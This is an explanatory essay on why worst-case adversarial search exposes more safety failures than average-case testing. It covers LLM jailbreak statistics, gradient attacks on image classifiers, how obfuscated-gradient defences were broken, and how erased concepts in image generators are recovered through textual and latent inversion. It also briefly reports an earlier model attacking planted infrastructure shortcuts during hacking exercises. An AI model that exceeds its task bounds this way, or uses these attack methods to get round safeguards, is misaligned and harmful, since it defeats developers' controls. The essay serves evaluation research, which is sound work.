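# Why average-case safety evaluation understates what a worst-case search finds

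## Two ways to test whether a model is safe

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does things its developer doesn't want it to do, such as explaining how to make a weapon or drawing prohibited kinds of pictures. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and outside researchers often repeat them afterwards. In an average-case evaluation, the tester runs the model on a fixed set of prompts (the inputs that users give a model) and counts how often it fails. In a worst-case search, the tester searches for inputs that make the model fail, often with a program that tries many candidates.

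Average-case and worst-case tests can give very different results for the same model. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 both ways. Averaged over five standard sets of safety questions, 91.59% of its answers were safe. The team then tried 30 known attack methods on each of 100 harmful requests, and the model resisted all 30 methods on only 6 requests. The two tests used different prompts and scoring, so one figure shouldn't be subtracted from the other, but the first figure alone would give a reader a poor idea of the second.

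### Requests, refusals and jailbreaks

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, meaning requests for content or help that the developer forbids. A jailbreak is an input written to get the model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A person or model, called the judge, decides whether an output counts as a failure. The judge is usually another language model, because paying people to review thousands of outputs is too expensive.

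The usual score for an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which the attacker gets the forbidden output. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the name is slightly misleading because the rate counts requests, not attacks. If an attacker fails 49 times on a request and succeeds on the fiftieth try, that request counts as a success. ASR@N is the rate when the attacker has N attempts per request, and it rises as N grows.

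Some researchers use "benign prompt" to mean an ordinary harmless prompt, such as a question about a medicine's side effects. Others use it for a harmful request in plain words, with no jailbreak or other attempt to trick the model. A model typically fails on the first kind by refusing needlessly and on the second by answering, so a single "benign-prompt" score could hide how it does on either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which publishes test results for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports the two separately. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

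Test sets sometimes include prompts that are not clearly harmful, and a high failure rate on such a set is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Models had been scored as failing on these prompts between 31% and 52% of the time with no jailbreak. Some of the prompts asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. The team judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities.

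### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. An attacker with black-box access sees only what the model returns. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences for image classifiers and similar systems, advises testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have long made the same assumption, known as Kerckhoffs' principle. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands the black-box ones, but a model that withstands every black-box attacker may still fail against a white-box one.

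Attacks also differ in when the attacker makes the choices. An attacker fixes a static attack before seeing how the tested model responds, but designs or adjusts an adaptive attack against the particular model or defence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both kinds. For the static test, OpenAI used attacker models to write jailbreaks against its earlier models, collected them into a fixed set and ran that set on Astra. For the adaptive test, attackers could probe Astra, read its answers and change strategy over several turns.

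The older models did worse on the static set, which OpenAI says is expected because the attackers had written the prompts to break earlier models. An attack can therefore be adaptive for one model and static for its successor. A new model may score well on last year's jailbreaks because it is robust, or only because nobody has yet tailored attacks to it. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. This helps, but those prompts were still fixed before Astra was tested on them. Carlini and colleagues are blunter, and consider tests that use only non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

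### The two quantities as formulas

Let $D$ be a distribution over requests and $g$ one request drawn from it. Write $f_g(x) = 1$ if the model's output on input $x$ counts as a failure for request $g$, and $0$ if it does not. An average-case evaluation estimates a mean:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim D}\big[f_g(g)\big]$$

Here the model gets each request just as it stands. For the worst case, let $A(g)$ be the set of inputs that the attacker may use in pursuit of $g$: the request itself, rewordings of it, added text, perhaps a whole conversation. The mean now runs over maxima:

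$$R_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim D}\Big[\max_{x \in A(g)} f_g(x)\Big]$$

A single successful input in $A(g)$ changes the term for that request from 0 to 1. When a model samples its outputs at random, as language models usually do, $f_g(x)$ is a probability, and an attacker may also improve the chance of success by submitting the same input again.

The set $A(g)$ needs limits. An attacker who could rewrite the model's weights would defeat any model, so the result would be of no interest. Security researchers therefore state a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A common limit for image classifiers is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount. Language has no equally natural limit, which is one reason two studies that both report a "worst case" may have measured different things.

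*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines these quantities for classifiers. Its strictest version is the worst loss over every possible input. Computing that would require searching the whole input space, so the paper instead uses the mean of local maxima, which has the form of $R_{\text{worst}}$ above. Even this can't be computed in practice, because a maximum over a vast set can't be reliably estimated from a few hundred or a few thousand samples the way a mean can.

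What a tester can do is run some particular search $S$, which returns an input $x_S(g)$ from the allowed set, and record how often it works:

$$R_S = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim D}\big[f_g(x_S(g))\big] \;\le\; R_{\text{worst}}$$

The inequality holds because no search can find an input more effective than the best one available. Every measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case, allowing for sampling error and assuming the judge is right. The gap is $R_S - R_{\text{avg}}$, where both rates are measured on the same requests with the same judge.

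### A thousand prompts and no failures

Suppose a model fails on 1 prompt in 100,000. A tester draws 1,000 prompts at random and runs them. The chance of seeing no failure is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{1000} \approx 0.99$$

so 99 testers in 100 would report a perfect score. That score is true of the sample, and the question is what it implies about the model. Surgeons met the same question when they began to report series of operations without a single complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a simple formula: after $n$ cases with no event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about $3/n$, for $n$ above 30. The formula, known as the rule of three, follows from asking how large the failure rate $p$ could be while a clean run still had a 5% chance. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p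 \approx -\ln(0.05)/n$, and $-\ln(0.05)$ is very nearly 3.

For 1,000 prompts without a failure, the limit is 0.3%, which is 300 times the model's true rate in this example. If users send ten million prompts a day, the true rate means about 100 failures daily, but the tester's result is compatible with as many as 30,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester would need roughly 300,000 prompts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that common jailbreak test sets hold only 100 to 500 prompts, so a result of zero failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6% for the largest sets and 3% for the smallest. Estimates are also uncertain when failures are common. For example, 75 failures in 150 prompts give a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%.

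The rule also assumes that the test prompts and the future prompts come from the same distribution. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking exercises and planted two pieces of the surrounding infrastructure as tempting shortcuts. Astra never attacked them, while an earlier model did in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI adds that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. More runs of the same exercise would tighten its bound but would not reduce the uncertainty about other settings.

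An attacker breaks the assumption on purpose. They need only one input that makes the model fail, so the failure rate across the distribution doesn't matter to them.

### Where the gap comes from

Three different things can make a search find more than a sample does, and a single reported gap often mixes them.

The simplest way to find a rare failure is to sample many outputs. If each draw fails with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ draws is $1-(1-p)^N$, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows for any $p$ above zero. Ordinary users do this unintentionally through the number of requests they make. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a model that gives safe answers in a small trial but reveals dangerous information when it receives billions of requests. Sampling a single prompt repeatedly also works. According to *Estimating Tail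 Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), models that look safe often have a small probability of producing harmful outputs, which a test that samples one answer per prompt will usually miss.

Average-case testing can also miss failures on kinds of input that the test set doesn't contain. The measured failure rate can then be exactly zero, and drawing more inputs from the same distribution won't change it. Beyer and colleagues note that widely used test sets consist mainly of short, repetitive, single-turn prompts in English. They think this helps explain why fairly naive changes of wording or language have worked as jailbreaks. An attacker can exploit such a gap with a static attack, without looking at the model's replies.

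A searcher can also use feedback from each failed attempt to choose a better next one. If a model fails on 1 input in 100,000, random draws need 100,000 attempts on average to find a failure. If each reply let the searcher rule out half of the remaining candidates, 17 attempts would be enough. Real feedback is much noisier, but the arithmetic shows why it matters so much whether the attacker sees gradients, a score or only a refusal. *CART* (2026), which presents an automated search system for language models, isolates the effect of feedback fairly well by comparing a plain replay of fixed test cases with an adaptive search that starts from the same cases. The search usually produced a higher failure rate, and the increase varied from model to model, as one would expect if the search was finding weaknesses specific to each.

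The gap in the GPT-5.2 figures has several sources. The model averaged 91.59% safe answers on the benchmarks, but only 6% of requests got a safe response under every attack. Ma and colleagues also report that 54.26% of responses were safe across all 30 attacks. Both 91.59% and 54.26% are means, but the second comes from different, more hostile inputs. The drop from 54.26% to 6% comes mostly from counting the worst result for each request instead of the mean over attacks, on the same 100 requests, though the judges also changed. Feedback contributes to both drops because some of the 30 attacks adapt to the model's replies. Those multi-turn attacks stayed effective on all the models, while fixed templates had limited success.

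### What a failed search is worth

If a random sample of 1,000 prompts produces no failures, we can put an upper limit on the failure rate in the population it came from. A search that finds nothing gives no such limit, because its attempts are one attacker's guesses rather than random draws from a population of interest. Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the true adversarial risk and the risk measured with that attack, which is $R_{\text{worst}} - R_S$ in the notation above. A low ASR can mean that few failing inputs exist or that the search was bad at finding them, and we can't tell which from the ASR alone.

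Sometimes the results show that a search was weak. On tests that combine text with images, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a safety score of 92.14% on benchmarks and 97.24% under attack. An attacker can always submit the plain request, so on the same requests the true worst case can never be safer than the average. The higher score must come from the choice of requests, the scoring, or attacks that worked less well than the plain requests.

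A failed search is some evidence that a model is safe. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary tries to make a system misbehave and cannot, there is strong reason to think it won't misbehave by chance either. This argument depends on the adversary being powerful. They call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, and can only approach this by trying hard to break the defence and failing. The record gives little reason to be confident that people try hard enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, regularly misses failures before release. It cites a public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent production models from seven companies.

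### Which test for which question

The expected harm across ordinary users is the average failure rate on prompts like theirs, multiplied by the number of prompts and the damage per failure. Estimating it requires test prompts that resemble real use, and many fixed sets do not. OpenAI builds its "Production Benchmarks" from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a set is useful for comparing a model with its predecessor, but it does not estimate the harm to ordinary users or the model's resistance to a determined attacker.

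When one success is enough to do serious damage, as with instructions for a weapon, how often the model fails with ordinary users matters much less than whether someone who is trying can get through, and how hard that is. Search is also useful when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it.

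A worst-case figure on its own loses information too. The five language models that Ma and colleagues compared scored between 66.60% and 91.59% on the benchmarks, a difference many users would notice. The models withstood all 30 attacks on between 0% and 6% of requests, a range that barely separates them on a sample of 100. Grok 4.1 Fast had by far the lowest benchmark score of the five but ranked second against the attacks.

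## Image classifiers and the failures that random testing misses

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cat" or "truck". Classifiers were the first well-measured case of a large gap between average-case and worst-case performance. They suit this measurement because each test picture has a known right answer and the tester can state exactly how far an attacker may change the picture.

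In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. The altered pictures, which they called adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

They also compared the optimised changes with random ones. One of their networks, which read handwritten digits, made no errors on its training images. Optimised changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), raised its error rate on those images to 100%. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the size of the optimised changes, caused errors on only 5%.

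### How gradient search finds the change

A training program adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss function $L$, which measures how badly the network scores the right category. An attacker with white-box access can instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the picture to raise the loss.

The attacker starts with a picture $x$ and its correct label $y$ and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. This gives one number for each colour value, showing how the loss would change if that value rose slightly. In the simplest attack, the attacker moves every value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

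$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy. A single step with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.3 of the range from black to white cut its accuracy to 6.4%.

A stronger attack takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

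$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The operation $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, so the search stays within the permitted set. This method is called projected gradient descent. The attacker can restart it from different random points near the picture and keep the best result.

Mądry and colleagues used the same search as a defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered pictures correctly. This aims to minimise the average, across pictures, of the highest loss an attacker can cause, which is $R_{\text{worst}}$ with the loss in place of a count of failures. They trained one network this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and let attackers change each colour value by at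 most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. The network was the same in every test, so its score fell only because the search improved.

They also restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual pictures and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own model, which still scores 44.04% under a stronger set of attacks.

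### Why random noise misses the nearest failure

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric explanation of why random noise has so little effect when a much smaller optimised change has a large one. A picture with $n$ colour values can be treated as a point in $n$-dimensional space. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to each value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near this point, at distance $d$ from it.

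Moving parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single bell-curve variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions there are. The network fails when it exceeds $d$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, the error rate $\mu$ in noise is

$$\mu = 1 - \Phi(d/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

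For a 1% error rate, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about $-2.33$, which puts the boundary $2.33\sigma$ away.

The full noise vector is far longer than that. Its squared length is the sum of $n$ squares, one for each value in the picture, that average $\sigma^2$ each, so its length is close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical draw has length $388\sigma$, and the nearest failure is about 167 times closer.

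A tester might try weaker noise, with a typical length equal to the distance to the nearest failure. To cross the boundary, nearly all of that noise would have to point in one particular direction out of 150,528. The noise's component in that direction would need to be 388 standard deviations from zero, which has a probability below 1 in $10^{32{,}000}$. The gradient at a flat boundary points straight across it, so an attacker who can compute the gradient doesn't have to guess the direction.

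More random testing helps little. If a classifier makes no errors on 1,000 noisy copies of an image, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.3% on its error rate in that noise. Under the flat-boundary assumption, the nearest failure is then at least $2.75\sigma$ away. A million copies without an error would raise that minimum distance only to about $4.5\sigma$.

To test whether real networks behave like this, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies of each picture, then used gradient search to look for the nearest failure. For most pictures from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the distance to the failure they found was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, they added noise with a typical length of 31.4 to a picture of a panda, and the network labelled one noisy copy in a thousand a miniature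 poodle. The formula predicted the nearest "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When they searched for any wrong label, they found an error at 0.024.

These results make adversarial examples less mysterious. If a network sometimes fails in heavy noise, we should expect it to also fail on some images very close to the original, and an average-case measurement can give a rough estimate of how close. But the measurement has to use noise much larger than the adversarial change, and the estimate depends on the shape of the decision boundary.

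The flat-boundary assumption can fail badly. If every error lay outside a sphere centred on the picture, and 1% of noise draws landed outside it, the nearest failure would be about as far away as a typical draw, and the factor of 167 would disappear. Adversarial training can make the boundary somewhat more like this sphere. Among the networks that Ford and colleagues compared with the formula, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from it most, with failures farther away than its error rate in noise implied. An adversarially trained digit classifier was a more extreme exception, because it resisted small changes but scored only 78.2% in Gaussian noise, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. Some two-dimensional slices through the space of pictures also show boundaries that are plainly not flat.

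The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for a boundary of any shape. If the error rate in noise is $\mu < 1/2$, then at least half of the noisy pictures lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This bound applies to noisy pictures, so a clean picture could still be far from any error.

### How published defences fell

By 2019, researchers had published hundreds of papers on defences against adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues knew of only one whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed, the adversarial training paper by Mądry and colleagues.

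In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine had evidence, but no mathematical proof, that they resisted white-box attacks. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, which hid the classifiers' failures without removing them. Some of the seven included a step with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and others used such a long chain of computations that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large. The researchers overcame these obstacles by using a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, averaging over the randomness, or rewriting the problem in other variables. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

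| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding pixel values, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning the picture with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

Adversarial training with the recoding step produced a less robust network than adversarial training alone. The developers had trained the network with the recoding step against a comparatively weak attack, and it failed against a stronger one.

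In the original results for that defence, the white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but pictures that the developers had prepared against a different network reduced it to 67%. A white-box search should do at least as well as that, so this one must have been performing badly. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a weak search: a one-step attack works better than a many-step one, random sampling finds failures that gradient search misses, or a larger permitted change doesn't raise the success rate. With no limit on the change, an attack on a classifier should always succeed, because the attacker can swap in another picture.

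Even an average-case test could have raised suspicion about the broken defences. Ford and colleagues tested several of them on pictures with Gaussian noise and found no improvement over an undefended network. This test doesn't require gradients or skill in attacking networks.

Developers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, as critics had urged. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, even though the defences' developers had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

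Later researchers tested how far language models could take over this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built an agent that broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. Another model broke 21% of the defences from research code. These figures date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Standard attacks and the present record

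Defences are hard to compare if each needs its own attack, because a high score may only mean that the tester was careless. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack as a common minimum test. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as a failure if any of them succeeds. Three use gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and needs only the network's outputs. Using different attacks helps because an attack that works well on most networks may fail badly on a particular one, and two attacks with the same overall success rate may succeed on different pictures.

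AutoAttack is partly adaptive, because it uses each network's responses to compute new pictures for that network, but it follows the same procedure against every defence. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack and invited outsiders to submit stronger attacks, so the leaderboard lists both the AutoAttack score and the best known result.

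On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which allows changes of up to 8/255, the top model classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly and 73.71% under attack. An ordinary network scores 94.78% and 0.0%. Accuracy therefore falls by about 95 percentage points for the ordinary network and 20 for the best defended one. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the best model scores 75.22% and 42.66%. The CIFAR-10 record for accuracy under attack has stood since 2024. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust models on that leaderboard, none newer than 2024.

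Some AutoAttack scores overstate a model's robustness. A model called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an attack adapted to its design lowered its score to 73.10%. Another defence's score fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Bunzel ranks models by the AutoAttack score alone and so names MeanSparse the most robust.

For one small network on the leaderboard, the worst-case accuracy is known almost exactly. Its developers proved that it classifies at least 32.24% of the test pictures correctly under every permitted change, and it still classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so the true figure lies between the two. The tradeoff is that it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

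Other robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 models scored on average 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. More computation may not remove the remaining failures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, whose model holds the record, studied how robustness grows with model size and data. They predict that robustness under current methods would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power.

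### What carries over to language models

As with image classifiers, a language model defence that stops one search may fail against the next. Researchers have since retested twelve language model defences in much the same way. The geometry doesn't carry over to language models, because it depends on inputs that can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A gradient can suggest a direction to move a token, but a small step in that direction usually lands on a point between tokens that matches no actual text. The attacker has to try substitutions instead, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, noted that automated attacks usually fell well short of 100%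 success even on undefended language models, and that human attackers did better. At that time, a failed automated search was therefore much weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an image classifier. Testers also lost a useful check, because even an unrestricted attacker isn't guaranteed to find a jailbreak.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, observe that researchers almost always let attackers of language models write anything, rather than setting a limit like 8/255. This is realistic, but it allows trivial cases. If an attacker supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the attacker has learned nothing new.

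Deciding what counts as a failure is also harder for language models. An image classifier is wrong when its label differs from the correct one, but people disagree about which answers are harmful, and the judge that scores the answers makes mistakes. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could use the judge as a filter and block everything it flags. The measured attack success rate would then be zero, even if harmful answers that the judge missed still got through.

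They doubt that researchers will secure language models while the much simpler image problem remains unsolved after a decade. They also record a more hopeful view that jailbreaks may be easier to solve in one respect. An image classifier must be able to give every label in the right context, but a language model could never produce certain outputs in any context. This works better for a narrow category such as weapon instructions than for "harm" in general, where the same sentence may be fine in one conversation and dangerous in another.

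Many current models accept pictures as well as text, which again gives attackers the kind of continuous input they had with image classifiers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defence for such systems that is at once practical at scale, provably sound and robust to the range of relevant attacks. Adversarial training, the main defence that held up in the research on image classifiers, becomes expensive for large models and doesn't transfer well to kinds of attack it wasn't designed for.

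## Image generators with a concept erased

A text-to-image generator draws a picture from a written prompt. Developers train generators on huge collections of pictures from the web, and the models learn to draw many things that developers don't want, such as nudity, the likeness of a real person or the style of a living artist. Concept erasure changes a generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or kind of content. It costs far less than retraining the model on filtered pictures, and filters miss some unwanted pictures.

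The obvious way to test whether a concept has been erased is to ask for it by name and count how often it appears. But the generator turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and an attacker who can change those numbers directly can use the same gradient search used on image classifiers.

### How a generator follows a prompt

Most research on erasure uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model with public weights. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, often 50. At each step, a denoising network receives the noisy picture $x_t$ and predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in it, and the program subtracts part of that prediction. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and decodes the result at the end. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture with a new seed.

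A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors called embeddings, and cross-attention layers in the denoising network use these to steer the picture. The network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt $c$ and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \alpha\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big]$$

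This is called classifier-free guidance. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the prompt steers the picture, and 7.5 is a common choice.

### Three ways to erase a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) retrains the network so that the concept's name steers the picture the wrong way. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, give its training target as

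$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \eta\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big]$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the original network and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the retrained network hits this target exactly and its prediction without a prompt stays the same. The guidance formula then gives $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \alpha\eta[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)]$, so a prompt that used to pull the picture towards the concept now pushes it away.

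Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training. The cross-attention layers multiply each embedding by a matrix of weights, and UCE replaces the old matrix $W_{\text{old}}$ with a new one, $W$. As *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025) explains, finding $W$ is a linear least squares problem, which a computer can solve directly. In outline, UCE minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

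The sum over $E$ maps the embeddings of the erased concept to the values $v_i$ of a harmless substitute. The sum over $P$ keeps the model's response to a list of other concepts close to its original response.

Receler adds small eraser modules to the network and uses adversarial training, in which the attacks are prompts that bring the concept back.

ESD and UCE both specify what the model should do for particular embeddings. An embedding far from those might still lead to the concept, and neither formula rules that out.

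### Plain and optimised prompts

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, compared the three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased ten everyday categories, including "cat", "airplane" and "automobile". For each category they wrote five plain prompts, such as "a photo of [category]", and ran each with 30 seeds, producing 1,500 pictures per method. They used an object detector to check whether the erased concept appeared.

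They then repeated the test with versions of the same prompts optimised by Ring-A-Bell, an automated attack that searches over text, guided by the text encoder's representation of the concept. Ring-A-Bell needs no access to the erased model, so it was a static attack on each one.

With plain prompts, the unmodified model drew the requested concept in 96.1% of pictures. Erasure cut this to 26.5% for ESD, 18.5% for UCE and 15.0% for Receler. Optimised prompts raised the rate by about 40 percentage points for ESD, to 66.7%, and by 18 for UCE, to 36.9%, but left it almost unchanged for Receler, at 14.8%. On the unmodified model, the optimised prompts worked no better than the plain ones, at 95.0%, so their advantage against ESD and UCE comes from getting round the erasure.

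Receler's average stayed flat, but with optimised prompts its rate for "automobile" rose from 50.7% to 78.9%, while its rates for "cat", "deer" and "horse" fell to zero. An attacker would have no reason to use an optimised prompt where a plain one works better. Taking the higher of the two rates in each category gives an average of 19.0%, which is 4 points above the plain-prompt average, and "automobile" accounts for most of the difference. This is still a weak test of Receler, because nobody had adapted the prompts to it.

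### Inputs other than text

Many users of image generators supply more than words. Textual inversion, a popular way to personalise a generator, takes a few example pictures and learns a new embedding for whatever they show. It keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the embedding until the model can reproduce the examples.

Pham and colleagues used this technique to attack seven erasure methods, to their knowledge all that had been published for Stable Diffusion up to September 2023. They assumed the attacker could read but not change the erased model's weights and had some pictures of the concept. They erased ten objects and used a standard image classifier to check whether the models could still generate them. When the prompt named the object, the classifier recognised it in 0.2% of pictures from models erased with ESD and 2.9% from those erased with UCE. With a learned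 embedding in place of the name, the figures were 60.1% and 59.4%, against 77.9% for the unmodified model. When people rated how well pictures matched an erased artist's style, the average score was 1.31 out of 5 before the attack and 3.85 after it.

ESD's plain-prompt rate was 0.2% in this experiment and 26.5% in M-ErasureBench, but the two tests used different objects and different judges. A classifier has to rank the erased object above every other category, while a detector only has to find it somewhere in the picture. An erasure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

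Pham and colleagues suspected that erasure was working as a kind of input filter. If $y$ is an input and $x$ a picture of the concept, the overall chance of producing $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_y P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Truly removing a concept would lower $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of generating an image $x$ of that concept from input $y$, for every input. On one account, erasure methods lower it only for a few inputs, such as the concept's name and close relatives, and leave it unchanged for the rest. Embeddings learned on an erased model also produced the concept in the original model, which is some evidence for this account. The attack had apparently found inputs that produced the concept before the erasure and still did afterward.

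When textual inversion recovers an erased concept well, the model probably still had most of what it needed to draw that concept, rather than learning it from the inversion. To check this, Pham and colleagues trained two small generators on handwritten digits and left one digit out of the second generator's training data. Textual inversion worked much worse for the missing digit. It also worked worse on Stable Diffusion for concepts that were probably absent from its training data.

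M-ErasureBench includes the same kind of attack, and a version for attackers who can't see the erased model's weights. These attackers learn the embedding on the original Stable Diffusion and then try it on the erased model. A third kind of input replaces the random starting noise. A technique called latent inversion runs the denoising steps backwards from a given picture to find starting noise that leads to it. Image editors use this technique to modify photographs.

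| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, from slightly noisy example pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting noise from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Starting noise from the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

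Receler resisted embeddings made without access to it, but an attacker with its weights brought the erased concept back in more than half of pictures. Weng and colleagues say such white-box access is rarely realistic, which is fair for a generator that runs on a company's servers but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

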